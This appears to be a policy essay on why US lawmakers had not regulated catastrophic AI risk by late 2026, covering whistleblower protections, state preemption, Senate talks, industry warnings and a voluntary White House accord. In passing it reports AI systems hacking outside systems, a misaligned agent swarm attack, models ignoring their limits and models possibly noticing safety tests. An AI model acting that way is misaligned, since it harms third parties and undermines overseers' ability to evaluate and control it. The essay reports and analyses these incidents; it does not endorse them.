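SB 53 closes part of this gap in California. It bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, although earlier drafts also covered contractors. An engineer who comes across an alarming result in other work may be unprotected, and so may anyone who takes such a result to a journalist,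 as the sources for Axios's November report did.

Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Lieu co-sponsors, has been waiting for a vote in a US House committee since May 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Most bills die in committee without a vote, so the delay is poor evidence that lobbyists blocked this one. In the EU, a general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

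Opposition to disclosure laws has also come from the White House. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he withdrew the bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back. In February 2026, Axios reported that the White House had told Utah's Senate leadership it was categorically opposed to the bill. Companies may have encouraged the White House, but the pressure on record came from the federal government, which was trying to stop a state from learning more about AI risks.

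### Overriding the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. If it did so without new federal rules, officials would lose most of the reports that California already requires and New York will soon receive.

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. House Republicans then passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Meta and many other technology companies wanted federal law to override state AI laws, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed the ban and called for a national law requiring developers to disclose how they test for dangers. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Technology companies had enough influence to get the proposal into a major bill,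 but it failed once governors, child-safety groups and members of both parties noticed it.

Trump tried to achieve something similar by executive order on 11 December 2025. An order cannot override state law on its own, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). On disclosure, he asked officials to identify state laws that force developers to report information in ways that might violate the First Amendment, and he asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national standard that would replace conflicting state rules.

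Michael Beckel of Issue One told Raw Story that the order was "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants". At least one company, OpenAI, had asked for this kind of relief in its March request. But Beckel was describing a pattern, not an exchange he had witnessed. David Sacks and others in the administration already opposed state regulation on principle, so Trump might have signed the same order without the companies' lobbying. By June 2026 the effort to override the states had stalled in the courts.

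Republicans also looked for other ways to preempt state AI laws. The White House sent Congress a proposal for a national framework in March, and in June its staff discussed combining preemption with popular child-safety bills, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*.

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a different trade that month in a 269-page draft. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, large developers would have had to disclose which risks they had assessed before each release, and the results. Licensed auditors would have checked the companies every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems. The draft would also have given CAISI, as the federal testing centre was then called, $300 million over three years, about ten times its current budget. The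 disclosure rules would have expired with the ban on state laws unless Congress renewed them. In *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026), one safety group said the plan did too little about advanced AI.

The two sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills and put its safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. Another part of the package would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

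Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that by September both the large developers and the safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. If he is right, the companies were no longer the main obstacle to federal disclosure requirements themselves. But many of them wanted a federal law to replace state rules, and a fight over that condition can delay disclosure as much as opposition to disclosure itself.

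In November Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws. It would also require more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models, according to Politico, as summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Lieu's kill-switch bill shows that a bill can fail to cover the incidents it is meant to address even without industry influence. It would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but only if the incident occurs outside structured testing and involves a system the company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack, which the bill's sponsors cited, began in a test with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it. ControlAI and other safety groups had endorsed the bill.

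### The Cruz and Klobuchar talks

The most serious Senate negotiations on AI safety in 2026 were between the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, she reported that disagreements had returned.

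Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the senators were discussing a bill requiring developers to take reasonable care. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers were complying and sent government auditors to test their products. Companies could have gone to court if the government tried to block a model, and states would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. Reuters learned these terms from a Senate aide and lobbyists, so lobbyists knew what was in an unpublished bill. That is evidence that they had access, but not that they wrote any of the bill.

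OpenAI was the most supportive developer. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical because they feared the result would let the industry police itself. An official who only counted companies for and against a "safety bill" would have listed Anthropic as an opponent, even though it wanted stronger rules.

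By the end of September the talks had stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on a bill and that he was frustrated. The parties' disagreement over how far the bill should go explains the failure at least as well as lobbying does. Even a bill they agreed on might have failed, because Trump had suggested that he would not sign new rules.

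In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Cruz told the Associated Press he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. A law that only overrides state rules is now much less likely. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can decline for now, but from January, Democratic House committee chairs will be able to subpoena the records.

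## What else could explain what officials believe and do?

By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no law on the dangers of advanced AI. Lobbying is only one possible reason. AI companies may have been open about the danger, or may even have exaggerated it. Officials may have understood the warnings but decided that slowing down was riskier, or they may have wanted a law and run out of time.

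### Companies that warn about their own products

Officials had plenty of chances to hear Dario Amodei's warnings before September 2026. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* (2025), he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making the decisions about AI. Axios reported that in January 2026 he published a 38-page essay on the "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage.

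On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His second was the Hugging Face attack, because he thought a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

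Amodei wanted every frontier developer to host outside evaluators. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the governments of those countries to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed that the pace needed to slow, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026). Altman added that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements, but he did not think companies had to wait for them.

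An industry trying to convince governments that AI is safe would not behave like this. But Amodei presented the botnet as a worry, not a test result. To check it, an official would need to know how well the newest models hack and how often they ignore their limits, and the developers hold most of that evidence.

OpenAI may have warned the public while holding something back. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that The New York Times revealed on 29 September that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly backed a slowdown 17 days earlier. The executives may have disbelieved the warnings rather than hidden them. But the public learned of the warnings from a newspaper, even though Altman had been talking about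 the danger for weeks.

Anthropic's share prospectus also lets us compare general warnings with specifics. American securities law can make a company liable for omitting a risk that matters to investors, so a prospectus is harder to dismiss as publicity than an essay. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had devoted 38 of more than 250. Anthropic told investors that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

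The length of Anthropic's list of risks is weak evidence of what its leaders believe. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026), noted that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Lawyers have good reason to add more, since it is harder to sue a company over a risk it has disclosed. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), even thought the company had played down the danger. He found only a brief mention of existential risk and noted that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI build better AI.

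A September draft of Anthropic's prospectus contained some useful admissions, including that models' possible awareness of its tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". But Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* (2026) notes that the draft gave no figure for the company's spending on safety. Elsewhere that month, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. Officials could therefore find a figure for only one kind of safety spending, in one week that the company had picked.

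### Does the industry exaggerate?

Some critics think AI companies mislead officials by saying too much about superintelligence. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. In their view, officials who assume that superintelligence is coming will ask how to make it safe but forget to ask what kinds of AI people want.

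Loi and colleagues also object to the arithmetic behind some of the warnings. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The expected loss is 80 million lives if we count only the 8 billion people alive today, and about 10 billion if we also count a trillion people who might live in the future. The second figure is larger than any present harm could be. But the 1% is a personal judgement, and nobody can observe it the way they can observe how often a coin lands heads.

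This is a good objection to treating such figures as measurements, but it does not show that officials should ignore the risk. Even to someone who gives future generations no weight, 80 million expected deaths would be an enormous loss. If the probability were one in a million, however, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, and an official might reasonably put discrimination or energy use first. The disagreement is therefore largely about the probability, and test results and incident reports are among the few things that could help officials judge it.

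The commercial part of the argument is that warnings about superintelligence cost companies nothing in the near term, because they keep their profits if AI stays under control and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. This was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. The Axadle Times reported that OpenAI scrapped a planned release in September 2026 because the model had failed to meet the company's safety standards. Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business.

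Attention to superintelligence also shows little sign of having displaced other concerns about AI. In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Take It Down Act of 2025, one of the few AI laws that Congress has passed, deals with a harm that already exists: people sharing intimate images, including AI fakes, without consent.

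As evidence of influence, Loi and colleagues cite a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led Chuck Schumer's AI forums. But Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the report from those forums emphasised new funding for AI and contained little about guardrails. If the fellow was meant to focus senators on catastrophic risk, he seems to have had little effect.

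In 2025, Tech Policy Press published an article on why policymakers acted as if AGI were imminent when most researchers doubted it. Some officials did, but others apparently did not believe the companies were working on superintelligence at all. Exaggeration could also have caused that disbelief, if officials learned from it to discount whatever technology companies say.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use safety tests and alignment techniques to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A company could do this even if it sincerely believed its own warnings.

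In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar case against Amodei's plan. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that each step would benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise any step that hindered it. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them. He also expects that evaluators working alongside Anthropic staff who earn five times as much will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

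METR's agreement with Anthropic partly addresses this, since the company cannot veto METR's findings. It does not address Karpf's point about government force, because Anthropic could decline to renew the agreement. Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators, so he and Karpf disagree more about whom outside evaluators should answer to than about whether they should be present.

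The Indian Express reports that Amodei also wanted waivers from antitrust law so that companies could agree on a slower pace. The suspicion of self-interest is strongest here, because a slowdown agreed among the leading developers might reduce the danger but would also reduce competition between them. Officials would need their own evidence about the models to tell how much of the slowdown served safety.

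None of this conflicts with the accusation that companies conceal information, since a company could exaggerate what its models will do in five years and also hide what one of them did last month.

### The race with China

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN on 13 September that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, The Straits Times reported. Donald Trump posted the next day that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Trump also said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026).

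Trump's post was about who should be in charge of AI, so it is weak evidence of what he knows. Johnson could know everything the developers know and still believe his argument. Amodei had made much the same argument in his January essay, writing that a substantial slowdown was untenable, partly because authoritarian countries would keep going. Few people in any government can have known more about unreleased models than Amodei did. By September, though, he thought a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead.

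The effect of a delay depends on how large that lead is. A six-month delay would halve American developers' lead if they are a year ahead, but would put China in front if they are only four months ahead. Alberto thinks China is so far behind that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which Clark reproduces in his newsletter, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone.

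China's reaction gave Johnson some support. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. If Chinese officials agree, they are unlikely to join a slowdown soon.

However, competition with China is a much stronger argument against slowing AI development than against disclosure. A developer that reported an incident confidentially to a federal agency would lose some staff time, and China would learn nothing unless the report leaked. Someone whose priority was beating China might even want the government to know more about American models, since an undetected failure could set the whole industry back. Competition with China therefore does not explain why federal law requires so little reporting.

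Officials may have gotten the China argument from industry. AI policy experts said in 2024 that companies regularly made it, and technology executives were using it earlier. In April 2018, a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing. If senators suggested breaking up Facebook, he planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

But security officials had their own reasons to worry. In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, so American officials could learn of its ambitions without hearing about them from lobbyists. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence the next year. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. The members also included people from Amazon, Microsoft,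 Oracle and Google. In its final report, in 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI. By then industry and security officials were making the argument together, and it is hard to tell who persuaded whom.

A better test of industry influence is whether officials still follow the argument when it costs an American company money. The Biden administration did in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which cost Nvidia sales. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The Axadle Times reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has advised Trump. Someone who thinks a few months' delay would lose the race should be very reluctant to sell the other side chips, although defenders of such sales say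 they keep China dependent on American technology, and they may be right. Trump's decision is better evidence of a company's influence than Johnson's remarks about China.

Scientific uncertainty gives officials another honest reason to wait. Forecasts of superintelligence range from next year to decades away, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot fully assess the safety of its own models. An official who doubts the danger may just be interpreting uncertain evidence differently. This uncertainty is a reason to hesitate before banning anything, but also to collect more evidence, so it explains opposition to incident reporting no better than the race with China does.

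### The White House Accord

Trump responded to the summer's incidents with a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with him on 29 September. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

Each company made four promises. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them at length:

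- It will monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
- It will have an internal team check that these controls work.
- It will work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- It will have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the teams' and auditors' reports.

The Accord's promises could do some good, since a board that receives an outside auditor's report may learn of a problem that executives had dismissed. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) reports that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing. None of the four promises requires a company to send the reports to the government, either. Companies may therefore learn more about their own models under the Accord without telling officials anything.

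The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks thought the job was done.

Trump signed within days of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had interacted with federal websites, and a day after the company scrapped the release of its newest model. The general facts were public when he chose self-regulation, and the Axadle Times reports that he has repeatedly dismissed warnings of existential danger as exaggerated. The problem looks more like a failure to act on information than a lack of access to it, although nobody outside the White House knows which technical findings he had seen. The guests at the signing lunch included Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Jeff Bezos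 and the heads of Microsoft and Google. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, but nearly all of them run companies that a law would regulate if the government passed one instead.

The administration has acted against Anthropic, a leading AI company, which it would be unlikely to do if it served the whole industry. Industry capture is therefore too simple an explanation. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that in February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models and the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. It also lists the June export restrictions that led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer.

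It might still favour particular companies. Lau and colleagues report that Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. Records of lobbying spending would not reveal that kind of relationship between a president and a company.

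### Gridlock and the calendar

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the ancient tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. Congress returned from its summer break on 14 September, six days after Jacob Coxon's warning, and the House had four legislative days left before its members went home to campaign. On 16 September, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but expected progress to be slow.

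Even popular bills take longer than that. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who led the failed Senate talks on AI safety, had also sponsored the Take It Down Act. Meta and other technology companies supported it, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. It still took 11 months from introduction to signature.

Congress also fails to legislate on subjects that members understand well. Hickok and Rotenberg list bills on deceptive AI in elections, political advertising, high-risk AI systems and personal data that had support from both parties but failed while Schumer led the Senate. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think his closed forums contributed, because the press and public never heard why the bills were needed.

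Responsibility for AI is also split among committees, because AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection. A member who wanted to require safety tests might have to win over several chairs, each with other priorities.

But Congress can move fast against a company. In March 2024 members introduced a bill to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Two days later, after a classified hearing, a House committee approved it by 50 votes to 0. It became law within two months, although TikTok lobbied hard against it and urged its users to call their representatives. The president supported that bill, and leaders of both parties let it through. In September 2026 the president and the Speaker both opposed quick action, which explains the lack of a law better than general gridlock does.

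If members had failed to act mainly because they had not heard the general warning, the surge of attention in September should have brought some bill close to passing, but none was close when the House left. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, since three weeks is a short time and most members still had no technical assessment of the unreleased models. Open opposition from the developers is also hard to blame, because Altman was asking for federal requirements and Amodei wanted the government to impose evaluators on his competitors. Their lobbyists may have said something different in private.

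Congress had more time after the election but had passed nothing by 1 December. Ted Lieu wanted a vote on his kill-switch bill before the new Congress arrived, but the bill remained in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. A lack of public concern was no longer the obstacle, since 56% of voters in one exit poll had called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to bring work on AI together. Cruz replied that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In the House, some incoming Democratic chairs lobbied against a similar panel to protect their own committees' powers.

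From January, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. If all of them backed a safety bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override the veto.
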